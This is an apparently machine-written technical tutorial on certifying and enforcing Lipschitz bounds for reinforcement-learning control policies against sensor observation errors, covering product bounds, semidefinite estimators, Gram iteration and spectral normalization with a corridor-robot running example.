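# Lipschitz-bounded and smooth policies for provable robustness to observation errors

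## Policies, observation errors and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz-bounded policy is a controller whose action can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its observation. This multiple is called the Lipschitz constant. Engineers want such a limit because sensors err, and a tiny sensor error can cause a neural network trained to control a machine to take a completely different action. Better training has not removed this problem. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences for learned controllers, still describes such controllers as vulnerable to perturbations that severely degrade their performance.

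### Observing and acting

A policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to an action. For example, a small robot might have to follow the centre line of a corridor. It measures its sideways distance y from the line, in metres, positive to the right. The policy maps y to a steering command a between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right). To keep the arithmetic easy, we ignore the robot's heading and inertia and assume that each command shifts it sideways by 0.1 × a metres before the next measurement.

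Each step earns a reward, a number that scores it. For the robot this could be minus the squared distance from the line. The discounted return adds the rewards up and gives later ones less weight:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is less than one. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights by trial and error to raise the expected return. Training usually uses accurate observations, so it raises the clean return, but a policy with a high clean return can still behave terribly when the sensor is slightly off.

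### Errors in what the policy sees

An observation perturbation changes what the policy sees but not the true state. If a robot is 2 cm right of the line and its sensor reads 3 cm left, the policy steers right and the robot moves farther from the line. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard formulation of this setting, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary may replace the policy's observation of the true state s with any state in an allowed set around s. The policy chooses its action based on the replacement, but the next state depends on that action and s. Their example is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall.

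The adversary represents the worst error the sensor could make, whether or not an attacker causes it. The usual model of noisy sensing, the partially observable Markov decision process, assigns probabilities to observations, so it cannot express a worst case. A guarantee against the worst error also covers every milder one, but it is pessimistic for sensors whose errors are mostly random.

The size ε of the allowed set means little unless the norm used to measure it is stated. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. If the robot also measured its heading, errors of 0.03 and 0.04 in the two readings would have ℓ2 size 0.05 and ℓ∞ size 0.04. The gap can grow with the number of readings, because an ℓ∞ budget of ε over n readings permits an ℓ2 length of up to ε√n. One driving task in the benchmark by Mohan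 and colleagues has 25 readings, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 there permits an ℓ2 length of up to 0.25. For images, the two sizes can differ far more. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) attacked an ordinary network that plays the video game Pong, and the smallest attack that made it lose averaged 19.5 in ℓ2 and 0.38 in ℓ∞.

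### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a policy π is the smallest number for which

‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ L ‖o₁ − o₂‖

holds for every pair of observations o₁ and o₂. If L = 2 and ε = 0.05, the action can change by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

For the robot, the policy a = −2y, cut off at −1 and 1, has L = 2. A 5 cm error changes its command by at most 0.1, a twentieth of the range from hard left to hard right. If the 2 is replaced by 100, the formula allows a change of 5, although the whole range is only 2 wide. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but adds no information. In this case, a 5 cm error really can change the command by the full range. When the robot is 2 cm right of the line, the policy steers hard left, but if the sensor reads 3 cm left, it steers hard right. A policy that jumps from −1 to 1 exactly at the line has no finite L.

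The Lipschitz constant depends on the units. With y in centimetres, the gentle policy has L = 0.02 but behaves exactly as before. Constants therefore can't be meaningfully compared across tasks or across two ways of scaling the same sensor.

A global Lipschitz constant holds over the whole input space, while a local one holds only in a neighbourhood of one input. The steep policy has a global constant of 100, but its command stays at the limit more than a centimetre from the line, so its local constant over a 5 cm neighbourhood of y = 0.3 is zero. A large global L therefore does not make a policy fragile everywhere. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note this caveat about their own method in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*. They still certify with the global constant, because the local one would have to be computed at every state the system can reach. Kwak and Hwang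 (2026) also point out, in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, that no single constant suits every region of the input space, and that imposing one on the whole policy can rule out the best policy.

A common attack searches within distance ε for the perturbation that changes the action most, and Barbara and colleagues equate this search with computing the local Lipschitz constant. Strictly, the attack maximizes the change and the constant is a ratio, so the change must be divided by the size of the perturbation. The result is an empirical lower bound on the true constant, because the policy may be steeper at perturbations the attack did not try.

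### Why learned policies come out steep

Much of the steepness arises because training does not favour smooth policies. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) observe in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that the standard formulation of reinforcement learning does not account for smoothness. Physical systems also often damp the effects of jitter. A vehicle's inertia, for example, filters out rapid steering, so a jittery command and a smooth one with the same average lead to nearly the same next state, and the learner has no signal that favours the smooth one. Shamass (2026) found in *ZAPS-DA* that reward depended little on jitter. A second network learned to imitate a time-smoothed copy of the first network's actions in a driving simulator whose reward ignores smoothness. Over 150 paired episodes, steering jitter fell by a factor of 14 to 21, with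 no significant change in success or crash rates. Reward fell by 6.3%, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Exploration adds to the steepness. A learner explores by adding random noise to the policy's output, and some of the noisy action sequences score well by chance. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) argue in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* that the policy is then fitted to the noise. Policies can become steep even where this clearly hurts performance. Mysore and colleagues built a one-dimensional tracking task, similar to the corridor robot example, in which the ideal action equals the observed distance to the goal, so L = 1. The algorithms they tried tended to learn policies that were close to two-valued switches and oscillated around the goal. Mysore and colleagues suspect that oscillation learned early in training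 acts as a local optimum from which the policy does not escape.

Sometimes, though, the steep policy is the right answer to the problem as posed. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out the classical argument. Suppose the action enters the equations of motion linearly and lies between −1 and 1. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, states that at each instant the best action maximizes

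−c(a) + k·a

where c(a) is the cost of acting and k measures how much future reward a small push in the positive direction would bring. What follows depends on the cost:

- If acting is free, only k·a remains. That is a straight line in a, and a straight line over an interval peaks at one end. The best action is 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative, so it jumps across the full range when k changes sign. Control engineers call this bang-bang control.
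- If the cost is |a|, the best action is −1, 0 or 1, again with jumps.
- If the cost is a², the peak lies at a = k/2, cut off at the limits, and it moves continuously as k does.

Six of the eight benchmark tasks in their table have no action cost. Accordingly, policies that could choose any action moved toward extreme actions on several tasks, and policies restricted to the extremes generally performed about as well.

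Evidence is mixed on whether policies that switch abruptly between actions are fragile. Seyde and colleagues found that two-valued policies handled sensor noise, delays and dropped signals about as well as unrestricted ones, perhaps because the robot's body smooths the jumps. But the unrestricted policies had also converged to near-switching behaviour, so this was hardly a test of steep against smooth policies. Stronger evidence comes from penalizing large and changing actions, which made the policies smoother but only slightly more robust. However, the disturbances in these tests were not chosen to do the most damage. Barbara and colleagues trained an unconstrained policy to swing up and balance a pendulum. Its torque flips sign across sharp boundaries, which is optimal when observations are exact, but a delay of 0.1 seconds or an optimized perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.11 was enough to stop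 it from holding the pendulum upright.

Practitioners often add a penalty on abrupt actions to the reward. According to Xie and colleagues, this is the prevailing approach for legged robots, but it needs manual tuning, and on hard tasks the other reward terms can outweigh it. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 80 kg humanoid to imitate recorded human motion, with and without penalties on effort and on rapid changes of action. Without the penalties, success on two sets of unseen motions rose from 98.18% to 99.46% and from 91.81% to 95.33%. However, the action rate, the mean squared change between successive actions, rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and they judged the result unfit for deployment. They removed both kinds of penalty at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness. Flattening a policy loses little return if its steepness is an accident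 of training, but it reduces return if the task rewards steepness, and at some safety boundaries the action has to switch sharply.

### Three things called smoothness

Spatial smoothness means that similar observations give similar actions, and temporal smoothness means that successive actions are similar. Mysore and colleagues introduced this distinction with their method CAPS, which penalizes both kinds of difference during training, and Kwak and Hwang note that most later work has kept it. Only spatial smoothness concerns observation errors directly, and neither property implies the other. If the robot skids 0.3 m between measurements, the gentle policy with L = 2 may appropriately change its command by 0.6 from one step to the next. Conversely, a policy's commands can vary little along the path it normally follows but jump sharply 4 cm to the side. A low action rate on undisturbed runs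 would not reveal this jump, but a 5 cm sensor error in that direction would.

A smoothness penalty lowers differences or slopes at the points sampled during training, but smoothness between those points depends on how the network happens to interpolate. A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every perturbation up to size ε. One way to obtain it is to build the bound into the network, for instance by spectral normalization, which rescales each weight matrix so that it cannot lengthen any vector.

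The literature's terminology blurs the difference between a proved Lipschitz bound and a smoothness penalty. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines a Lipschitz-constrained policy as one with bounded sensitivity, which sounds like a proved property. It then notes that for policies with random actions, the usual way to impose the constraint is to penalize a gradient during training. This penalty encourages smoothness but does not certify a bound.

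### From the network to the robot

The case for Lipschitz bounds rests on a chain of claims, each of which can be weak. The first concerns the network's Lipschitz constant, L. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a certified upper bound on L, a number proved to be at least as large as the true constant. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses this method but notes that the product can be loose compared with the policy's true sensitivity.

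If a policy network has Lipschitz constant L, an observation error of at most ε changes a continuous command, such as steering, by at most L × ε. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, L limits how far the scores can move, and the chosen action is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap between the two highest scores is large enough.

Reward is harder to guarantee because, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, perturbations compound along a trajectory: one wrong action leads to a different state, where the next error occurs. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst loss in return is at most a constant times the largest change a perturbation can cause in the policy's action distribution. The constant grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)², so it is very large for common discount factors.

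A derivation in *CMR* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, follows that compounding step by step. Let x be the distance between the perturbed run and the unperturbed one. The two actions then differ by at most L(x + ε), because the policy sees both the real displacement and the sensor error. If the next state changes by at most L_f times the combined change in state and action, the new distance is at most

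L_f (x + L(x + ε)).

The published derivation omits the term L·x from this line, so the growth rate it gives does not depend on the policy. With the term restored, the distance can grow by a factor of L_f(1 + L) per step, and a policy with a smaller L both slows this growth and shrinks each new error.

For the corridor robot, the same reasoning gives a new distance of at most 1.2x + 0.01, which allows a deviation of 1.87 m after twenty steps. The robot actually stays much closer to the line. Under a = −2y, its next position is 0.8y minus 0.2 times the sensor error, so if it starts on the line and the sensor error never exceeds 5 cm, it always stays within 5 cm of the line. Under the same errors, the steep policy can take it 14 cm away. The 1.87 m bound is loose because it accounts for how strongly the policy reacts but not for the fact that it steers back towards the line. A proof of stability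 has to use that direction, which requires a model of the robot as well as a bound on the network.

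## Bounding the sensitivity of a finished policy

Training produces a policy's weights but not its Lipschitz constant. Anyone who wants to know how far a sensor error can move the action has to work L out afterwards, and for most networks the best available answer is a pair of numbers with L somewhere between them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a certified upper bound from the weights.
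2. Search for the steepest change in action that the policy really makes. This gives an empirical lower bound.
3. Multiply in the effect of every processing step between the sensor and the network, and between the network and the motors.
4. Before issuing a certificate, recompute the matrix norms behind the upper bound with a method that cannot return too small a value.

### Multiplying the layers

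An ordinary network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer turns its input x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. An activation function acts on each entry of the result separately. The most common one, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero.

If a linear layer receives two inputs u and v, the constant b cancels and the outputs differ by W(u − v). The length of that difference is at most ‖W‖ × ‖u − v‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the most that W can stretch any vector in the Euclidean norm. The ReLU cannot move two numbers farther apart. For example, 5 and −3 are 8 apart, but after the ReLU they are 5 and 0. A network with K linear layers therefore satisfies

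L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the trivial bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extended it to any computation that software can differentiate automatically. Their algorithm, AutoLip, multiplies constants along a path and adds them where paths meet. A block that adds its input to the output of a branch with constant 3 therefore has a constant of at most 1 + 3 = 4.

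The product is always valid but can be far too large. Take the small network

relu(x) − relu(−x),

which equals x for every x, so its true constant is 1. Its first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x) and has spectral norm √2. Its second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and also has spectral norm √2. The product bound is √2 × √2 = 2. Ten such blocks in a row still compute x, but their bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

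The excess comes from the ReLU between the two layers. The first layer stretches its input by √2, but the ReLU sets one of the two entries to zero, which undoes the stretch. The second layer would stretch by √2 only if both entries changed by equal and opposite amounts, and the ReLU prevents that.

Trained networks have the same problem. Scaman and Virmaux fitted networks with 20 neurons per layer to a function of two inputs, so that a grid search could find the steepest slope with good accuracy. The product was 33 with four layers and 19,248 with ten, while the grid search found slopes of 6.6 and 17.1. If the ten-layer network steered a robot between −1 and 1 with an observation error of 0.05, the product would allow the steering to change by 962, which is vacuous because the steering can change by at most 2. A constant of 17.1 would allow a change of 0.86.

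Scaman and Virmaux attribute much of the gap to misalignment between layers. Each matrix stretches one direction most, and a layer's longest output rarely points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In an idealized case with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, they calculate that the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π for each activation layer.

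### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, every hidden neuron is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. The pattern of on and off neurons determines the slope, and the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope over all the patterns that occur. A network with n hidden neurons can have 2ⁿ patterns, so checking each one soon becomes impractical as n grows.

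Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Their proof chooses the weights so that the squared slope under an on–off pattern σ equals σᵀHσ, for a matrix H that they can choose. Finding the steepest slope then means maximizing a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

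Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their result covers input errors measured in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

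Both results concern worst-case networks, so they do not rule out good bounds for a particular policy. Jordan and Dimakis also built an exact method, LipMIP, which represents each neuron's on–off state as an integer variable and passes the problem to a standard optimizer. It computes the local Lipschitz constant of a single-output network over a bounded region. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis doubt that it will scale to large image classifiers, but control policies can be much smaller. For example, the pendulum policies that Barbara and colleagues trained without a Lipschitz bound had four layers of 32 hidden neurons.

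### What semidefinite programs exploit

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which bounds all the layers together instead of one at a time. It relies on a single fact about activation functions: the slope between any two points on a ReLU or tanh curve lies between 0 and 1. Compare the network's behaviour on two observations, and let z be the change in a neuron's input and h the change in its output. The slope condition is then

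h(z − h) ≥ 0.

Now let Δo be the change in observation and Δa the change in action. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and one non-negative weight tᵢ per neuron such that

ρ‖Δo‖² − ‖Δa‖² ≥ 2 × (the sum of tᵢhᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ) over all neurons)

for every possible Δo and every possible set of changes hᵢ. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side is then never negative either, so ‖Δa‖ ≤ √ρ ‖Δo‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on L. Because every term is quadratic, the requirement amounts to a condition on the eigenvalues of one matrix. Finding the smallest ρ that meets it is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that solvers can take to its global minimum.

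A second small network, relu(x) − relu(x − 1), rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, like a command that reaches its limit. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, and LipSDP gives exactly that, while the product bound is 2. The network's slope is the first neuron's slope minus the second's. Both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1 in magnitude, but the product of spectral norms doesn't capture this cancellation.

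LipSDP does not help with relu(x) − relu(−x), however. The two slopes add up, and the slope condition allows both to be 1 at once. The condition also holds for an activation function that leaves its input unchanged, which would make the block compute 2x. A bound that covers both cases must be at least 2 for one block and at least 1,024 for ten. As *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes, the matrix condition is sufficient for an upper bound but does not generally yield the Lipschitz constant itself.

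Restricting the inputs can fix this. If x always lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the first neuron in every block is on and the second is off, so their slopes are exactly 1 and 0, and the bound for the whole chain falls to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses this idea by giving each neuron its own slope range. The resulting bound is local, so one computed for inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 does not apply to a reading of −0.1. A certificate based on a local bound has to cover the policy's operating range plus the largest observation error.

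Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version of LipSDP with extra constraints that link pairs of neurons, intended to be more accurate, but this version is invalid. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) constructs a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore about 1, yet the linked version accepts any bound above zero. The version with one weight per neuron, described above, remains valid. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the linked version's bounds almost coincided with simple lower bounds, but this is no longer evidence of accuracy, since an invalid method's bounds can be too low.

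Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) provide better evidence in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*. Their method, GLipSDP, replaces LipSDP's single large matrix condition with a smaller one for each layer. For an 18-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, the product bound was 25.97. GLipSDP gave 13.64 after 229 seconds on a notebook computer, and a search for steep changes found 13.32, so GLipSDP's bound was at most 0.32 too high. They had trained their networks with a penalty on large weights to keep the constants low, so the method may perform less well on networks trained without one.

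Memory is the main constraint. LipSDP's matrix grows with the number of hidden neurons, and on a 32 GB notebook it ran out of memory on every purely convolutional network in the comparison except the smallest, a two-layer network. GLipSDP handled more of the networks but also ran out of memory on the larger image classifiers. Users can then split a network into parts and multiply the parts' bounds, but this brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a newer method called ECLipsE needs memory that does not grow with depth and gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's. There is little reason to settle for the product bound when a policy reads a few dozen sensor values through a small network, but policies that read images are harder to bound tightly.

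Two other estimators come with restrictions. SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, splits the network at its activation layers and searches each layer's on–off patterns separately, which cut the ten-layer bound from 19,248 to 2,463. Wide layers have too many patterns to search exhaustively, so Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent for them. This can miss the worst pattern, so the result is an estimate and not a certificate. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, which can bound L directly for errors measured in the ℓ∞ norm. LiPopt requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and its optimization problems grow very quickly. Without shortcuts for sparse networks, a single hidden layer of 100 neurons with a small image as input leads to about 1.5 million variables.

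### Searching for the steepest change

To get a lower bound on L, Barbara and colleagues look for an observation o and a perturbation v of size at most ε that maximize the ratio

‖π(o + v) − π(o)‖ / ‖v‖.

Gradient ascent repeatedly changes o and v in the direction that raises the ratio fastest. It can stop at a local peak, so the search should start from many points, including observations that are rare in normal operation.

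Using gradient ascent to maximize the size of the policy's gradient fails for a ReLU network, because the policy's gradient is constant within each linear piece and its size therefore gives no direction to follow. Software can also report wrong gradients at the corners between pieces. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. At x = 0, PyTorch takes the ReLU's slope to be zero and reports a gradient of 2. A ratio of output differences avoids this error, provided that v is large enough for rounding not to dominate the ratio.

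The result depends heavily on the quality of the search. On the ten-layer network where grid search found 17.1, Scaman and Virmaux's simulated annealing, a randomized search, found only 5.77. A low result therefore does not show that a policy is smooth, but a high one does show that it is not. Barbara and colleagues found a ratio of 738 for their unconstrained Pong policy, so no valid upper bound for that policy can be lower.

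Dividing the lower bound by the upper bound gives the tightness, which equals one when the two meet.

| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten blocks of relu(x) − relu(−x) | 1 | 1,024 (product) | 0.001 |
| Ten-layer network with two inputs | 17.1 | 19,248 (product) | 0.0009 |
| Ten-layer network with two inputs | 17.1 | 2,463 (SeqLip) | 0.007 |
| 18-layer digit classifier | 13.32 | 25.97 (product) | 0.51 |
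| 18-layer digit classifier | 13.32 | 13.64 (GLipSDP) | 0.98 |

A tightness near one shows that both numbers are accurate. A low tightness can mean either that the upper bound is loose or that the search was weak. Using annealing instead of the grid search would have reduced the ten-layer network's tightness to a third of its value in the table, for the same network and upper bound.

### From the raw sensor to the motor

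The network is only part of a deployed policy. Software usually rescales the sensor readings before they reach the network and converts the network's output into physical units. AutoLip's rule also applies to these steps, so each one contributes a factor to the bound.

Suppose the corridor robot's network has a certified bound of 2, and its distance sensor can be off by 1 cm. The software divides each reading by 0.1 m, the standard deviation of the readings during training, and gives the network the last four readings together. A tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1, and the steering gear converts this to an angle between −30° and 30°.

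| Step | Factor | Largest error after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | – | 0.01 m |
| Division by 0.1 m | 10 per metre | 0.1 |
| Four readings together | 2 | 0.2 |
| Network | 2 | 0.4 |
| tanh | at most 1 | 0.4 |
| Conversion to degrees | 30° | 12° |

Multiplying the network's bound by the raw sensor error and by 30° gives a maximum of 0.6°, which is twenty times too small.

**Observation scaling.** Dividing observations by a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies L by 10. If every reading has its own standard deviation, the smallest one determines the factor. A sensor whose reading hardly changed during training might have a standard deviation of 0.001, which multiplies L by 1,000. Applying this factor separately often overestimates the sensitivity, because the network may give that reading little weight. Multiplying the scaling into the first weight matrix before taking the spectral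 norm gives a bound that is never looser and often tighter. Engineers can instead leave L alone and state ε in rescaled units, but doing both counts the scaling twice. They also have to freeze the standard deviations, because L changes if the software keeps updating them after deployment.

Policies often receive several recent observations as stacked frames, so that they can infer speed. If each of four frames has an ℓ2 error of ε, the stack has an ℓ2 error of √(4ε²) = 2ε. If each frame has an ℓ∞ error of ε, the stack's ℓ∞ error is also ε, because this norm measures only the largest single error. Stacking also makes errors last longer, because one bad frame stays in the stack for four decisions.

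**Norm conversion.** Video-game policies commonly read four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If every pixel is off by one grey level out of 255, the ℓ2 error is √28,224/255, or about 0.66, which is twice the error for a single frame. A policy with L = 10 could change its output by up to 6.6 because of an error that nobody would notice on a screen. The true worst case may be much smaller, because the policy reaches this bound only if it is most sensitive to a pattern that involves every pixel equally. Bounding L directly in the ℓ∞ norm avoids the looseness that comes from converting between norms.

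**Action scaling and output functions.** Scaling an output from the range −1 to 1 to a range of ±30° multiplies L by 30. With several motors, the widest range determines the factor. Clipping a command at its limits has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does tanh, although its slope falls to about 0.01 at an input of 3. The sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4, so using a constant of 1 for it gives a valid bound that is four times larger than necessary.

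**Recurrent state.** Some policies carry a memory from one step to the next, and old observation errors survive in it. Suppose that each step keeps at most A times the existing error in the memory and adds at most B times the new observation error, and that the action changes by at most C times the error in the memory. If A is less than one, the error in the action never exceeds

C × B × ε / (1 − A).

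With A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, the bound is 10ε. With A = 1.1, it grows without limit and exceeds 1,100ε after 50 steps. A bound on a single step of a recurrent policy is therefore of little use unless A is known. The same applies to a policy that receives its own previous action as an input. GLipSDP can handle one type of memory, linear state-space layers, but it bounds the size of the whole output sequence relative to the size of the whole error sequence and does not limit each action separately.

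Some processing steps have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a heading reported between −180° and 180° jumps by almost 360° when the robot turns slightly past the limit, and no bound on the network can compensate for this. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the heading removes the jump, and that conversion has a constant of 1 when the heading is in radians.

A factor is easy to overlook in such an audit, but the search for a lower bound can reveal the omission. The search should perturb the raw sensor readings and measure the change in the final motor command, with all the software in between. If it finds a steeper change than the upper bound allows, the upper bound is wrong.

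### Norms that cannot come out too small

Most software computes spectral norms by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and measures how much W stretches the result. Each round brings v closer to the direction that W stretches most. The spectral norm is the largest stretch that any vector undergoes, so the stretch of a particular v cannot exceed it. Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below, and stopping early underestimates it.

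*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that an underestimate of L produces a false sense of security, because a certificate's error tolerance is calculated by dividing by L and so comes out too large. Small errors also accumulate when the estimates for each layer are multiplied. If each of ten estimates is 1% too low, their product is almost 10% too low.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each round replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm and makes the largest singular value dominate the others. After n rounds, the method computes the Frobenius norm of the latest matrix and takes the square root n times. The results below compare the two methods on a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, whose spectral norm is 3. Power iteration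 starts from a vector that weights both singular directions equally.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Gram iteration in a program whose correctness they proved by computer. They also showed that an existing certifier for image classifiers, which had no such proof, contained a bug in its power iteration that made the computed constants far too small for layers with very small weights. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to a perturbation of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues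 found successful attacks no larger than that on 8,682 of them.

When power iteration has converged and the code is correct, the difference is tiny. On an ordinary digit classifier, the unverified program certified 95.76% of the images and the verified one 95.74%. Power iteration is fine for monitoring a policy during training, but a final certificate needs a proven upper bound on the norm. Computing one used to be slow, taking tens of hours in exact arithmetic for one colour-image classifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) cut this to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in ordinary double precision and adding a proved allowance for rounding. Using the plain Frobenius norm would be faster still, but on Murray's networks it and a similar formula overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over all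 layers by a factor of at least 10,000. Results from semidefinite solvers need a similar check, because the solvers stop at a numerical tolerance and their answer may slightly violate the matrix condition.

Rounding also affects the policy itself. Because a computer rounds every intermediate result, two nearly identical observations can give outputs that differ by a small fixed amount, so strictly speaking the running program has no Lipschitz constant. If rounding moves the action by at most δ, the change in action is at most Lε + 2δ. In Murray's tests on normally trained classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding broke certificates only for perturbations of about two millionths or less, but with 16-bit numbers the method could not certify any input. This matters for policies that run in low precision on small onboard computers.

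### What to report

A Lipschitz bound is of little use to other people without the details needed to interpret it:

- **The norm** for observations and for actions, and any conversion between norms.
- **The units** of both, and whether the bound covers the raw sensor readings or only the network's rescaled inputs.
- **The error size ε**, and whether it applies to one reading, one frame or the whole stack.
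- **The upper bound**, with the method and version that produced it, and the region in which it holds if it is local.
- **The lower bound**, with a description of the search.
- **The clean return**.

The clean return belongs on the list because a low L is easy to achieve. A policy that always takes the same action, for example, has L = 0. Barbara and colleagues used two types of layer with built-in bounds to train two kinds of Pong policy, both with a certified bound of 10. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, the policies that used spectral normalization averaged −19.4, and the other kind averaged 19.5.

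## Fixing the bound through the network's layers

An engineer can also choose L first and build the policy from layers that keep it within that bound, whatever the trained weights are. Barbara and colleagues built both kinds of Pong policy mentioned above this way, and the large gap between the scores of the two kinds came from the type of layer.

### Choosing L before training

The bound depends on how much error the machine can tolerate. Suppose a 1 cm sensor error must not change the corridor robot's steering by more than 3°. The software described earlier turns that 1 cm into an error of 0.2 in the network's input, and the steering gear turns each unit of the network's output into 30°. The network's Lipschitz constant can then be at most 3 / (30 × 0.2) = 0.5.

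The usual construction takes layers g₁ to g_K, each with a constant of at most 1, and adds two scaling steps:

π(o) = √L × g_K(… g₂(g₁(√L × o)) …)

The layers cannot lengthen a difference between two inputs, so the bound comes only from the scaling steps, which contribute a factor of √L each. Multiplying the output alone by L gives the same bound. For ReLU layers it also gives the same set of policies, because relu(√L × z) = √L × relu(z) and training can adjust the layers' constants to match. With tanh, the placement of the scaling matters because a larger input saturates the neurons sooner.

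A single L sets the same bound for all sensors. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, earlier work on humanoids typically imposed one bound for all directions. Replacing the √L at the input with a separate factor for each reading lets the policy respond strongly to a commanded speed and weakly to a noisy joint sensor.

Training an ordinary network and dividing its weights afterwards works badly because the division shrinks the range of the outputs, as Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. The ten-layer network from the previous section had a product bound of 19,248 and a steepest known slope of 17.1. Dividing its output by about 1,925 would bring the bound down to 10, but it would also reduce that slope to 0.009, so the policy would hardly react to its observations.

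The constraint therefore has to apply during training. The learner adjusts an unrestricted matrix V, and the network uses a matrix W computed from V. The formula for W keeps its spectral norm at or below one for every V. Software can differentiate through the formula, so the learning algorithm and the reward do not change. The bound holds after every update, even if training goes badly.

### Spectral normalization

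The simplest formula divides the matrix by its spectral norm:

W = V / ‖V‖

Normalization shrinks every direction by the same factor, although only the most stretched direction has to shrink that much. Take a matrix that triples the first entry of its input and leaves the second as it is. After normalization, the first entry passes through unchanged and the second shrinks to a third. If the next layer's matrix triples the second entry instead, the normalized layer shrinks the first to a third. Together the two layers shrink both entries to a third, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1/3, but their certified bound is 1. Five such pairs in a row have a true constant of 1/243, and their certified bound is still 1.

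A policy with L = 10 built from these ten layers could never have a slope above 0.04, so most of its bound accounts for stretching that never happens. Training could avoid this by finding matrices that stretch all directions equally, but the formula doesn't require it. Prach and Lampert add that the gradient shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the layers, which can slow or stop learning.

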